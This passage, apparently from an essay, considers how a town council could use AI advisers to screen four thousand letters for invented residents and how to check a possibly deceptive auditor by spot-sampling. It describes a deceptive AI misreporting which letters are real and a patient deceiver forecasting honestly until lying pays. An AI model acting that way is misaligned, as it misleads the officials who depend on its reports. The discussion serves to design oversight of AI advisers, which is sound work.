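An honest AI could do checks that no town can afford to pay people to do. It could read all four thousand letters, compare the names with the electoral register, look for the same argument in different wording, and give the clerk a short list to follow up. Fact-checking is less useful here, because letters from invented residents can contain nothing but true statements about buses.

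A deceiver can offer the same service. Suppose one AI reports that 3,700 of the letters are inventions and the other 300 are real, while a second AI reports the opposite. The council doesn't know which is honest. For about £20, the clerk picks five letters from each group and checks whether the senders exist. If all five senders from the 300 are real and none of the five from the 3,700 are, he learns that the second AI's report is worthless without having to trust either AI. An auditor's claim can be made credible this way whenever the evidence takes a lot of work to find but a sample of it takes little work to check.

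The method doesn't work for questions that nobody can check before the vote, such as whether the system will still be saving money in its eighth year. On those questions the council has to rely on trust, and people are poor at telling a reliable AI from an unreliable one by how it talks. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people can come to believe an honest adviser more than a deceptive one only where someone regularly finds out who was right and tells them.

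A council could ask competing AI advisers for forecasts on small matters that settle within months, such as passenger numbers on a new route, and publish the results. This would expose careless advisers and clumsy liars, though a patient deceiver would forecast honestly until it had enough to gain from lying. The council should also use advisers built by different developers, because several copies of one system will share the same mistakes. And it should ask each adviser mainly to point to evidence that a person can inspect.

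If the backer asked an honest AI to write the four thousand letters and it refused, it might also have evidence of the campaign that no outsider has. Refusing doesn't stop him, since he can try another model. Telling the council might, but if an AI reported its users' requests to outsiders, people could no longer use such systems privately, and it would sometimes accuse a novelist or researcher who had an innocent reason for asking.

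Developers can take a middle course, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they investigate accounts and publish their findings on influence campaigns. Developers' records are also better evidence than the AI's own word. A deceptive AI can easily claim that a rival's backer asked it for false letters, but it would have more trouble producing a dated record of the request that the developer signed at the time.
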